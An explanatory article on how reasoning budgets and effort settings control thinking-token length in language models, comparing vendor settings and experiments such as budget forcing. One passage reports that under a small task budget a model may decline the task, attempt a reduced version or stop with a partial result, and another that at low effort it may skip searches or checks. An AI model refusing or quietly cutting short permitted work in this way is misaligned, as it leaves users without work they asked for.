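# How reasoning budgets are controlled and whether token counts measure effort

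## Thinking tokens, budgets and the several meanings of effort

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate work before it gives an answer. Developers call this work thinking or reasoning, and they measure its length in tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes and produces. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens per response, depending on the problem. A reasoning budget is a limit or target for that length. Users set budgets to save money and time, and researchers set them to find out what additional thinking achieves. Both groups tend to say that a longer run involves more effort, though they use the word "effort" in at least four ways.

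An example helps keep those uses apart. Suppose a user gives a model a mathematics problem and asks for 1,000 thinking tokens. The model generates 1,400 and then gives a wrong answer.

### Tokens and chains of thought

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, one token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The user in the example asked for roughly 750 words of reasoning and got about 1,050. These conversions are approximate. An encoding may treat "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front as different tokens, and two models can split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens, so the amount of text in 1,000 tokens varies between models.

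Language models generate text one token at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) states that producing K tokens takes K serial runs of the model. In this basic procedure, the 1,400 thinking tokens therefore took 1,400 runs, one after another, and the answer could begin only after the last run.

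Thinking tokens can affect the answer because they stay in the text from which the model computes everything that follows. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this can matter. It defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that leads to the final output. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model replied 27. When the example included the working, the model first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9.

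Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought lets a model use more computation on problems that need more steps. To test whether the extra computation alone would improve accuracy, they prompted models to output a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. It was also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer. So for these 2022 models, which learned the format from a few examples in the prompt, extra tokens without content did not improve accuracy.

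Those early chains were part of the visible reply. Reasoning models usually put their chains in a separate thinking region, between an opening and a closing marker, and the answer follows. The model ordinarily generates the closing marker itself, so controlling that marker is a convenient way to end thinking early or prolong it. Some developers let users read the region. OpenAI withholds the text, reports the number of tokens and bills them as output. Some of its models also think between parts of the visible answer and between calls to outside tools, and those tokens count as thinking tokens.

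### How the reasoning became long

Long chains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI drew wide attention to the method in September 2024 with its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more time spent thinking on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not release the training recipe or the raw chains of thought.

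The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, whose training used two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning inside the marked region. For each question the model generated 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with those of its group:

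$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely in future if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without the format reward, if 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 each while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This score applies to the whole attempt, so helpful and unhelpful steps in a correct attempt get the same credit.

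Neither reward depended on response length, but R1-Zero's responses still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens during training, and when it doubled the cap late in the run, length and accuracy both jumped. The length of R1-Zero's reasoning therefore depended on which responses were rewarded and on the token cap, neither of which users could set.

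### Why users want control

Cost is the plainest reason. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, gives o1's price as $60 per million generated tokens. At that rate, the example's thinking cost 8.4 cents, where the user had asked for 6 cents' worth. The difference is trivial for one question but matters more for agents, systems that call a model many times to work through a task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at software tasks that the model GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, a named level such as low or high. Raising the setting increased the mean cost of these tasks from $0.27 to $1.24 each.

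Models generate tokens one at a time, so more thinking tokens mean a longer wait. When Sui and colleagues asked two models whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, QwQ-32B took 19 seconds to reach the right answer and DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds.

More thinking can raise or lower accuracy. In the o1 results it improved accuracy, at least on hard mathematics. But Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that each problem had a range of lengths within which R1 did best, and that accuracy dropped substantially beyond it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports diminishing returns from one effort level to the next, and in some cases a fall in accuracy. Researchers use the term overthinking for reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, or that makes the answer worse. A wrong answer after 1,400 tokens could come from too much thinking or too little.

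### Three places to control length

A user or developer can influence how much a model reasons by changing the request, the generation process or the training. Sui and colleagues group the methods in their survey in much the same way.

To control reasoning through the request, the user names a token budget, as in the example, or picks an effort setting. Whether the model complies then depends on its own behaviour. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (2025) says that models follow length limits in a prompt "to some extent", and Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 struggled to do so. If nothing enforces the budget, it is not unusual for a model to use 1,400 tokens when asked for 1,000.

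The software that runs the model can control the length of its thinking during generation. The best-known technique is budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes for the model s1-32B. If thinking reaches the limit, the software inserts the closing marker and the model moves on to its answer. If the researcher wants more thinking, the software suppresses the marker and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In the example, budget forcing at 1,000 tokens would have made the model answer from whatever it had worked out by then, without generating the last 400 tokens. A hard cap on total output is cruder, since it cuts the text off without prompting for an answer. OpenAI warns that a response can hit such a cap before any visible text appears, in which case the user pays for the thinking and receives nothing.

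Training can change how the model responds to a request. One method, L1, adds the instruction "Think for N tokens" to each training problem. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the tokens requested and the tokens used. With a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the example would score $-400\alpha$, a correct answer of the same length would score $1 - 400\alpha$, and a correct answer in exactly 1,000 tokens would score 1. The user still states the budget in the request, but the model has been trained with a penalty for missing it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) contrasts budget forcing, a heuristic imposed from outside, with L1's learned control. Other training rewards favour short correct answers, which makes a model briefer in general but doesn't give the user a way to adjust the length.

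### Four things called effort

In product menus, effort is the level that the user requests. OpenAI's guide describes its setting as one that "guides the model on how much to think". In this sense, the effort in the example was 1,000 tokens, regardless of how many the model used or whether it answered correctly. A named level specifies even less than a number does. Most of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested offered a level called low, but the lowest setting at which GLM-5.2 reasoned at all was called high, so a comparison of two models "at high effort" may match only their labels.

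Effort can also mean the number of thinking tokens the model used, which in the example was 1,400, or 40 percent more than requested. The amount used can differ greatly from the amount requested. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six reasoning tasks. On arithmetic, where the reasoning chains were already short, both models used about as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low.

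Hu and Wang measured computation by the number of thinking tokens, which they conceded is "a coarse proxy". Speculative decoding, which Leviathan and colleagues introduced, shows one reason. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single run. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that if the small model drafts five tokens at a time, each has an 80 percent chance of passing, and the small model's own computation is negligible, text is generated 3.69 times as fast with 1.63 times the arithmetic. The token count in the example would still be 1,400, but the text would arrive sooner and take more computation.

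Thinking tokens may account for only part of an agent's cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, because the longer runs increased input charges. When "effort" means the resources used, readers need to know the unit: thinking tokens, all tokens, arithmetic operations, seconds or dollars.

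Another approach measures effort by how late in the model's processing its prediction of each token settles. A language model is a stack of layers, and the computation for every token passes through all of them. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) introduced a measure that tracks how the prediction changes from layer to layer. It calls tokens whose predictions settle only in the deeper layers deep-thinking tokens, and their share of all generated tokens the deep-thinking ratio. If 280 of the example's 1,400 tokens settled late, the ratio would be 0.2. A run half as long with the same 280 would have a ratio of 0.4, which would count as more effort by this measure despite the lower token count. A high ratio does not mean that each token took more computation, because an ordinary model runs every layer whether or not the prediction is still changing. The ratio cannot be calculated from the facts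 of the example (1,000 tokens requested, 1,400 used, answer wrong) because it also requires data from inside the model.

In everyday use, effort means trying. For a model, that means being ready to use more tokens when they would help. This describes behaviour and leaves open whether the model experiences anything. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) pursue a related aim they call adaptive reasoning, in which a system uses tokens where they improve reliability and stops when more are unlikely to help. They use two stopping rules. One ends the run when the model is confident, which risks a wrong answer, and the other ends it when the problem looks unsolvable, which risks stopping too soon. Either rule could have ended the example at 1,400 tokens.

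Whether the model in the example was trying depends on what would have happened if it had kept thinking. A researcher could test this by resuming the thinking at token 1,400 many times and letting it run to 2,000. If most of the continuations reached the right answer, the model had stopped while more thinking would still have helped. If none did, stopping there lost nothing, and the run is no evidence either way about whether the model keeps thinking when doing so would help. The 400 tokens beyond the request are also ambiguous, because the problem may have required them or the model may track length poorly.

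Buyers face a similar difficulty. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose customers cannot tell whether they needed it, even after seeing the result. Even if the answer had been correct, the user would not know whether 600 tokens would have been enough.

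## What developers' documentation says the settings do

The user in the example would have trouble asking for 1,000 thinking tokens in late 2026, because developers usually have to choose a named level of thinking for current models. Anthropic no longer accepts a number of thinking tokens for its newest Claude models, and it requires at least 1,024 for older ones. OpenAI offers named levels. Google accepts a number for its Gemini 2.5 models but recommends levels for Gemini 3.

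The companies' developer documentation is good evidence about which settings exist and which requests their servers accept, because the companies control both. It is weaker evidence about what a model does at each setting. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude "almost always thinks" at high effort. This describes the behaviour Anthropic intends, and the guide gives no measured frequency. *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide for customers who use Claude through AWS, has "almost always" in one paragraph and "always" in its table of levels. The companies' tables list typical uses and trade-offs for each level, but not how many thinking tokens to expect.

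### From numbers to levels

Anthropic's first control was a number, `budget_tokens`, which developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) could set as a token budget for thinking. Anthropic's guide at the time described the budget as the "maximum number of tokens" Claude could use for reasoning and, further down, as "a target rather than a strict limit". *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's later guide to the same setting, still describes the budget as a target and notes that the model may stop well short of it.

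Anthropic deprecated `budget_tokens` with its Claude 4.6 models, advising developers to stop using the setting although it still worked. Claude 4.7 and later models reject it with an error message, which Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* reproduces, with directions to use adaptive thinking and an effort level instead. In adaptive thinking, the model's output determines whether any thinking comes before the answer to each request and how long it runs. Claude may therefore answer an easy question without any thinking tokens, whereas it thought on every request under a fixed budget.

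Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

Google made a similar change, from token budgets to named levels, between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The Gemini 2.5 models have a `thinkingBudget`, which ranges from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Pro and from 0 to 24,576 on Flash, where 0 turns thinking off. A value of −1 selects what Google calls dynamic thinking, in which the amount of thinking varies with the complexity of the request. For Gemini 3 models, Google recommends `thinkingLevel`, which has up to four settings (minimal, low, medium and high). Gemini 3 still accepts a budget so that older programs keep working, but Google cautions that using one with Gemini 3 Pro "may result in unexpected performance".

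OpenAI's `reasoning.effort` setting has seven possible values, and some models accept only a subset of them. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists `max` among the additions in GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra return an error if a developer selects `none`.

| Company | Effort setting | Levels, depending on the model | Token budget for thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | `budget_tokens`; Claude 4.7 and later reject it |
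| Google | `thinkingLevel` | minimal, low, medium, high | `thinkingBudget`; for Gemini 2.5, with limited support in Gemini 3 |
| OpenAI | `reasoning.effort` | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | None in its reasoning guide |

Each company now has a leading model in which developers cannot switch off thinking. These models include Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google says that even at Gemini's minimal level, a model may still reason briefly on complex tasks.

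### Why the companies prefer levels

Amazon says adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed `budget_tokens`, but gives no benchmark or comparison to support this. Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, and for long agent tasks where some steps benefit from more reasoning than others.

For example, one customer might ask a customer-service system for the opening hours, and the next might dispute a bill that involves three refunds and a change of plan. A budget of 2,000 tokens might be too small for the dispute. The question about opening hours probably wouldn't use all 2,000, but under a fixed budget Claude would still think before answering it, and the operator would pay for that thinking. One effort level can cover both requests if the model adjusts well to the difficulty of each. Amazon's sentence doesn't establish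 whether it does, so that has to be tested in experiments.

Anthropic says fixed budgets suit workloads that need predictable response times or precise control over the cost of thinking. That advice is somewhat at odds with its description of the budget as only a target, but developers can still compare a model's token use with a loose target. The 40 percent overshoot in the running example is an adherence error, calculated as the tokens used minus the tokens requested, divided by the tokens requested. If the user had asked for medium effort, there would have been no requested number to put in the formula. The change from token budgets to effort levels therefore makes it harder to tell, at least from one response, whether a model has done what the user asked.

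Developers who used the token budget to turn thinking off may also run it unintentionally. A request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on Claude Sonnet 5 it runs with adaptive thinking, and the developer pays for the tokens. Setting the budget to zero doesn't turn thinking off, because Sonnet 5 rejects budgets. AWS tells developers to disable thinking explicitly.

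### How the setting reaches the model

Anthropic says that its servers write the effort level into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it generates anything. The level then affects the response in the same way as any other instruction in the prompt, rather than by making the serving software count tokens and stop the model at a limit.

A script from Anthropic shows that changing the effort level prevents a request from reusing the prompt cache. Prompt caching lets servers save the computation from one request and reuse it for another that begins with the same text. The script sends three requests about a passage from a novel. The first stores 3,546 tokens in the cache, and the second, at the same effort level, reuses all of them. The third changes the level from high to medium, reuses none of the stored tokens, and has to store 3,546 again. This suggests that changing the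 level alters the prompt, because if software outside the model only counted tokens, the prompt would have stayed the same and the third request could have used the cache.

The older token budgets worked in much the same way. In a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic changed `budget_tokens` from 4,000 to 8,000 between requests and lost 1,370 tokens of cached text, because the number was also part of the prompt. The budget was an instruction to the model, not a hard limit that stopped it at that number of tokens, so when Anthropic replaced numbers with levels, it changed the instruction's wording.

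OpenAI does not explain in its guide how the effort level reaches the model. Developers can change the level partway through a conversation by inserting an update between messages and leaving the original setting alone, which OpenAI says preserves the start of the prompt for caching. This would make sense if the original level were part of that text, as it is with Claude, but the evidence is indirect.

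An effort level that works as an instruction can conflict with other instructions. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage thinking, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to suppress it. It recommends adjusting the effort level first, because the level is "a calibrated control" and a phrase's effect can depend on its exact wording. Researchers comparing effort levels need to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, because other sentences in it could also change the amount of thinking.

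### Soft guidance and hard limits

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI likewise says that within each effort level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones. A higher level is therefore meant to produce more thinking on a given problem, but a hard problem at low effort could easily use more tokens than an easy one at high effort.

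Google warns that a model might "overflow or underflow" its `thinkingBudget`, depending on the prompt. It doesn't say how often or by how much, so researchers have had to measure this themselves.

Anthropic's `max_tokens` and OpenAI's `max_output_tokens` are hard caps on everything the model generates in a response, including both thinking and visible text. The server enforces them at every effort level. In the running example, a cap of 1,200 tokens would have ended the response during the thinking, and a cap of 1,500 would have left 100 tokens for the answer.

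For this reason, both companies recommend high caps. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for thinking and output at first. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest levels, and at 128,000, the model's maximum, for agentic coding with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A cap that large prevents an extremely long response but has little effect on how long the model thinks about an ordinary question.

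When responses stop at the cap, Anthropic says developers can raise the cap if the task needed the reasoning, or lower the effort if the model was overthinking. To choose, developers need to know which happened, but the interrupted response may not show it.

Developers can find out how many tokens a response used. Anthropic's servers report thinking tokens separately from the total. In one of its examples, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking. Google and OpenAI report similar counts. The visible text is a poor guide to the number of tokens used, because it may contain only a summary of the reasoning. With these counts, a developer can run the same tasks at each level and compare the results. Anthropic calls this an effort sweep and recommends it for several of its models. The results can provide information missing from the documentation, for that developer's tasks and that version of the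 model.

### The same word can mean different things

Anthropic says its effort setting affects all the tokens in a response, including thinking, visible text and calls to outside tools. At lower levels, Claude tends to combine several operations into fewer tool calls and to start work without explaining its plan. At higher levels, it may make more calls and write more detailed summaries. OpenAI describes its setting more narrowly, as a control on reasoning. Developers use a separate setting, `text.verbosity`, to choose how detailed the visible answer should be.

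In practice the difference may be smaller. Anthropic's notes on individual models say that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter answers in the prompt instead. These notes seem to conflict with the general statement that effort affects all tokens, but they are probably the better guide to those two models because they describe specific behaviour that developers would otherwise run into.

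A lower effort level can also change which work the model does. Anthropic says that with long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. Such a run uses fewer tokens partly because the model does less of the work. A developer who looked only at the thinking tokens could miss this, because skipping a search also removes the tool call and the text it would have returned.

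The effect of a given level also changes between versions of the same model family. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses a different calibration from Claude Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking. It also says that medium effort on Claude Sonnet 5 is comparable to high effort on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that Claude Opus 4.7 follows its effort level more strictly than Claude Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium. OpenAI advises developers moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their existing setting and the one below it, because the newer model can often match the older model's quality with fewer tokens.

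Default effort levels can also change between models. A program that never specified an effort level ran at high on Claude Opus 5, but it will run at medium if its developer switches to Claude Opus 5.5 and changes nothing else. If thinking tokens then drop, the cause could be the new default, a different calibration, or a model that needs fewer steps to solve the same problems. Setting the level explicitly rules out only the first explanation, so effort labels should be compared cautiously even between models from the same company.

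OpenAI also offers a pro mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, in which the system does what OpenAI calls "more model work" before it returns a single final answer. OpenAI charges for all the tokens from that work at the model's standard rate. Developers set pro mode separately from the effort level, so they can combine it with low effort. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort in both modes. A report that GPT-5.6 ran at medium effort is incomplete unless it also states the mode, because pro mode may have used many more tokens to produce an answer of the same length.

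### A budget for a whole task

Anthropic has dropped token budgets for thinking on its newer models, but it offers a different kind of token budget for agents, called a task budget. It covers everything new that the model processes during a task, including thinking, tool calls, tool results and visible text. By mid-2026, task budgets were in beta on four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, effort controls how deeply the model reasons at each step, while the task budget controls how much work it does overall.

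A task budget mainly adds a running countdown of the tokens left, which the servers insert into the conversation and update as the work proceeds. A model given only an effort level, which is a fixed instruction, has no external record of how many tokens it has used. Only the model receives the countdown, so the developer has to add up usage separately.

Anthropic describes an example in which a developer gives Claude 100,000 tokens to check software for security problems. Claude thinks, then asks to run a command that looks for vulnerable components. The developer's program runs the command and sends back the result. Claude thinks again and asks for a search of the code, then writes its report once it has the search result.

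| Turn | Tool result received | Tokens generated | Counted this turn | Budget left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | 81,000 |

The developer's program sends the whole conversation again on every turn, but the budget counts each part only once. Over the three turns, the program sends about 20,820 tokens of input and Claude generates 15,000. The total of about 35,820 is nearly twice the 19,000 that the budget counts. Caching can make repeated input cheaper, but the countdown still doesn't measure the bill. It also doesn't measure how much the model thought, because the 19,000 includes 6,000 tokens for the written report in the last turn and 4,000 from tools.

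Anthropic recommends setting the budget once, unless the program shortens the conversation by summarising earlier turns. If a developer updates the remaining budget on each request while also resending the full conversation, the countdown falls too fast, and Claude may finish earlier than the budget requires. After a summary, the developer needs to supply the remaining amount because the servers keep no record of what Claude used before it.

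Task budgets are also soft limits. Anthropic says Claude sometimes exceeds one to finish an action that would cause more trouble if left half done. The hard limit is still `max_tokens`, but it applies to each request separately, so a cap of 8,000 would not have stopped any of the three turns in the example, even though they generated 15,000 tokens in total.

If a budget is too small for a task, Claude may decline the task, attempt a much smaller version of it or stop with a partial result. Anthropic calls this "refusal-like behavior" and gives the example of a coding task that would take several hours but has a budget of 20,000 tokens, the minimum it accepts. It tells developers who see unexpected refusals to try raising the budget before they change anything else. To choose a budget, it suggests running a representative set of tasks without one and starting at the 99th percentile of their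 token use. When a model declines a task because of its budget, the low token count doesn't show that the task was easy.

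## Experiments that stop or prolong thinking during generation

A token budget in a prompt is only an instruction, but the software that runs the model can enforce a limit because it handles each token before the model generates the next one. Researchers can write such software for open-weight models, which they run on their own machines. They can then change the length of the thinking while keeping the model and the question fixed, and see how this affects the answer.

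### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. Their software counts thinking tokens and inserts the end-of-thinking marker at the limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To prolong thinking, it replaces the marker the model generates with "Wait", and can do this several times in one response.

In one example, the model s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to end its thinking. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three. "Wait" contains no hint about the mistake, so it probably works through associations learned in training. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Tarunokusumo and Cunha, 2025) notes that in a later version of the s1 training data, words such as "Wait" come before revisions of the previous step.

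Muennighoff and colleagues built that training data from 59,029 questions, largely in mathematics and science, using a Google Gemini model to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long reasoning because they assumed harder problems need more thinking tokens. The resulting set, s1K, has 1,000 examples, of which their grader judged only 53.6 percent correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 processors and produced s1-32B.

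They proposed three measures for comparing ways of controlling length. Control is the share of test runs whose thinking stays within set limits, so if $k$ of the $n$ runs on a benchmark do so, control is $k/n$. Scaling is the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens, taken over every pair of runs. With the runs numbered from the shortest thinking to the longest, it is

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{p_j-p_i}{T_j-T_i}$$

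where $T_i$ is the average number of thinking tokens in run $i$ and $p_i$ is its accuracy. If accuracy is 30 percent at 2,048 tokens and 40 percent at 6,330, that pair has a slope of about 2.3 percentage points per thousand tokens. Performance is the highest accuracy in any run.

### Forced limits compared with requested limits

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a version of the model on prompts that included a budget, such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". They tested it on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, first with only the prompted budget and then with budget forcing at the same limit.

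| Tokens requested | Tokens used, request only | Accuracy | Tokens used, with forcing | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

When the prompt requested a token budget but nothing enforced it, the model used between 7,000 and 8,300 tokens regardless of the budget. At the smallest budget, its adherence error was about 6.8, compared with 0.4 in the running example. Requests alone still scored 40 percent on control because the two largest budgets were higher than what the model used. Budget forcing necessarily scored 100 percent because software enforces the limit.

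Forcing reduced the number of correct answers from eight to one at the tightest limit, but made no difference to accuracy at 2,048 tokens and above.

Other kinds of request also worked poorly. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited the number of reasoning steps, the model wrote longer steps under tighter limits, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256. Asking s1-32B for "a short amount of thinking" increased its average token count on the AIME from 6,109 to 8,033.

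The evidence that prolonging thinking helps is weaker. Without intervention, s1-32B solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems. It solved 16 with one or two added "Wait"s and 17 with four, and adding six brought no further improvement. On the 2025 AIME, four "Wait"s raised the number of problems solved from 8 to 11. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 92.6 percent without "Wait", 93.0 percent with two and 92.2 percent with four.

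A week later, the same group released s1.1, trained on the same questions but with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Wait" once or twice did not change its score on either AIME, but adding it twice raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 60.6 to 63.6 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can change significantly between runs even with identical settings, so a gain of one or two AIME problems could easily be noise.

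### How serving software enforces a cap

Commercial serving software can enforce a thinking cap with a logits processor, a piece of code that edits the model's scores for possible next tokens. These scores, called logits, become probabilities through the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Setting a score to minus infinity makes that token's probability zero. When thinking reaches the cap, the processor does this to every token except the end marker, so the model can generate nothing else.

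NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes a processor of this kind. If the count reaches the budget in the middle of a line, the processor by default allows up to 10 percent more tokens, or 1,100 in total for a budget of 1,000, so that the model can finish its sentence. Operators can also change the text it inserts, for example by adding "Final answer:" after the marker.

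For some models, NVIDIA also offers a `low_effort` option, which it describes as a "soft, advisory hint" that doesn't cap the number of thinking tokens. NVIDIA tells developers to use the budget when they need strict control.

Some models are hard to use without a cap. In 2026 tests, *Mellum2 Technical Report* found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never generated the end marker on a noticeable fraction of prompts and kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. The Mellum2 developers used the reasoning budget in vLLM, a program for running language models, to end the reasoning after 32,000 tokens.

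Qwen3's developers trained it on examples with reasoning and on examples with an empty thinking region. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model that learns both modes also becomes able to answer from incomplete thinking, which makes a thinking budget possible. When thinking reaches the budget, the software inserts an instruction to stop thinking, followed by the marker that ends the thinking region.

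That sentence may itself affect the answer. Qwen3's version mentions limited time, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) includes a control in which the software inserts only the marker. *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing, uses "Time is up." A model might answer more hastily after such a sentence even if it has had plenty of tokens, so a comparison between capped and uncapped runs could mix the effects of wording and length. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) found that at short budgets, accuracy depended substantially on how the answer was obtained from unfinished reasoning.

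A token limit also has to leave room for the answer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a single cap of 256 tokens covered both thinking and answer. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B scored 18.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 87.5 percent under the same cap with thinking off. The cap cut off 98.6 percent of the responses with thinking, and the few that finished were all correct. As a remedy, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) tested ending thinking at 512 tokens and allowing another 1,500 for the answer. This cut off far fewer responses than a total cap of 512 did, but the test can't separate the benefit of the forced ending from that of the larger allowance.

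### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Extra room for the answer creates another problem, because the model can use it to keep reasoning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, capped thinking at 500 tokens in small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On MATH-500, this cap sometimes led the models to write much longer solutions after the thinking ended. Their complete responses were often about 2,000 tokens or more, longer than with a cap of 1,000.

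In the running example, budget forcing at 1,000 tokens would have reduced the adherence error for thinking to zero. But if the model had then used 400 tokens of its answer to work through the rest of the problem, the user would have saved nothing. A count of thinking tokens would exclude those 400 tokens because they would be in the answer.

Moving reasoning into the visible response isn't always a failure. *EntroCut* (2026) deliberately ends thinking early and lets the model continue solving the problem in its visible response, where it digresses less. Zhang and colleagues found that budget forcing cut the average response length of their smallest model by almost half, with comparable or better accuracy. A cap can therefore save tokens overall, even though it doesn't set the length of the response.

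Models can also fail to finish their answers after a forced stop. Tarunokusumo and Cunha trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on long reasoning examples, then gave it 256 thinking tokens per step and 512 for the final answer. On GSM8K questions, 75 percent of its responses were cut off at the limit with one step, and 85 percent with 16 steps. Sometimes the model kept correcting itself after the prompt for a final answer until it ran out of tokens.

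### How little thinking is enough

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (July 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, on 200 problems from each of three mathematics sets. They forced thinking to end at 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and compared the results with runs that had no thinking cap but a ceiling of 10,000 tokens.

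The study defined the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest cap at which accuracy reached at least 95 percent of its uncapped value and stayed there at every larger cap. This budget was 256 tokens for GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the caps tested met the criterion for the AIME problems.

In 56.5 percent of uncapped AIME runs, the model ended its thinking naturally, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5 percent of those answers were correct. In the other runs, it reached the ceiling while still thinking, and only 11.5 percent of the answers were correct. The largest cap was 4,096 tokens, about the average length of the runs that ended naturally, so even that cap must have interrupted many runs that would have ended on their own.

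The 256-token result is less certain than it looks. It was the smallest cap tested, so an even smaller one might have been enough. For MATH-500, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 256 to 4,096, the whole range of caps. Oladri and colleagues also don't report how long the answers were after the forced stop. If the model moved its reasoning into the answer, as similar models did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, then the 256 thinking tokens were only part of the reasoning.

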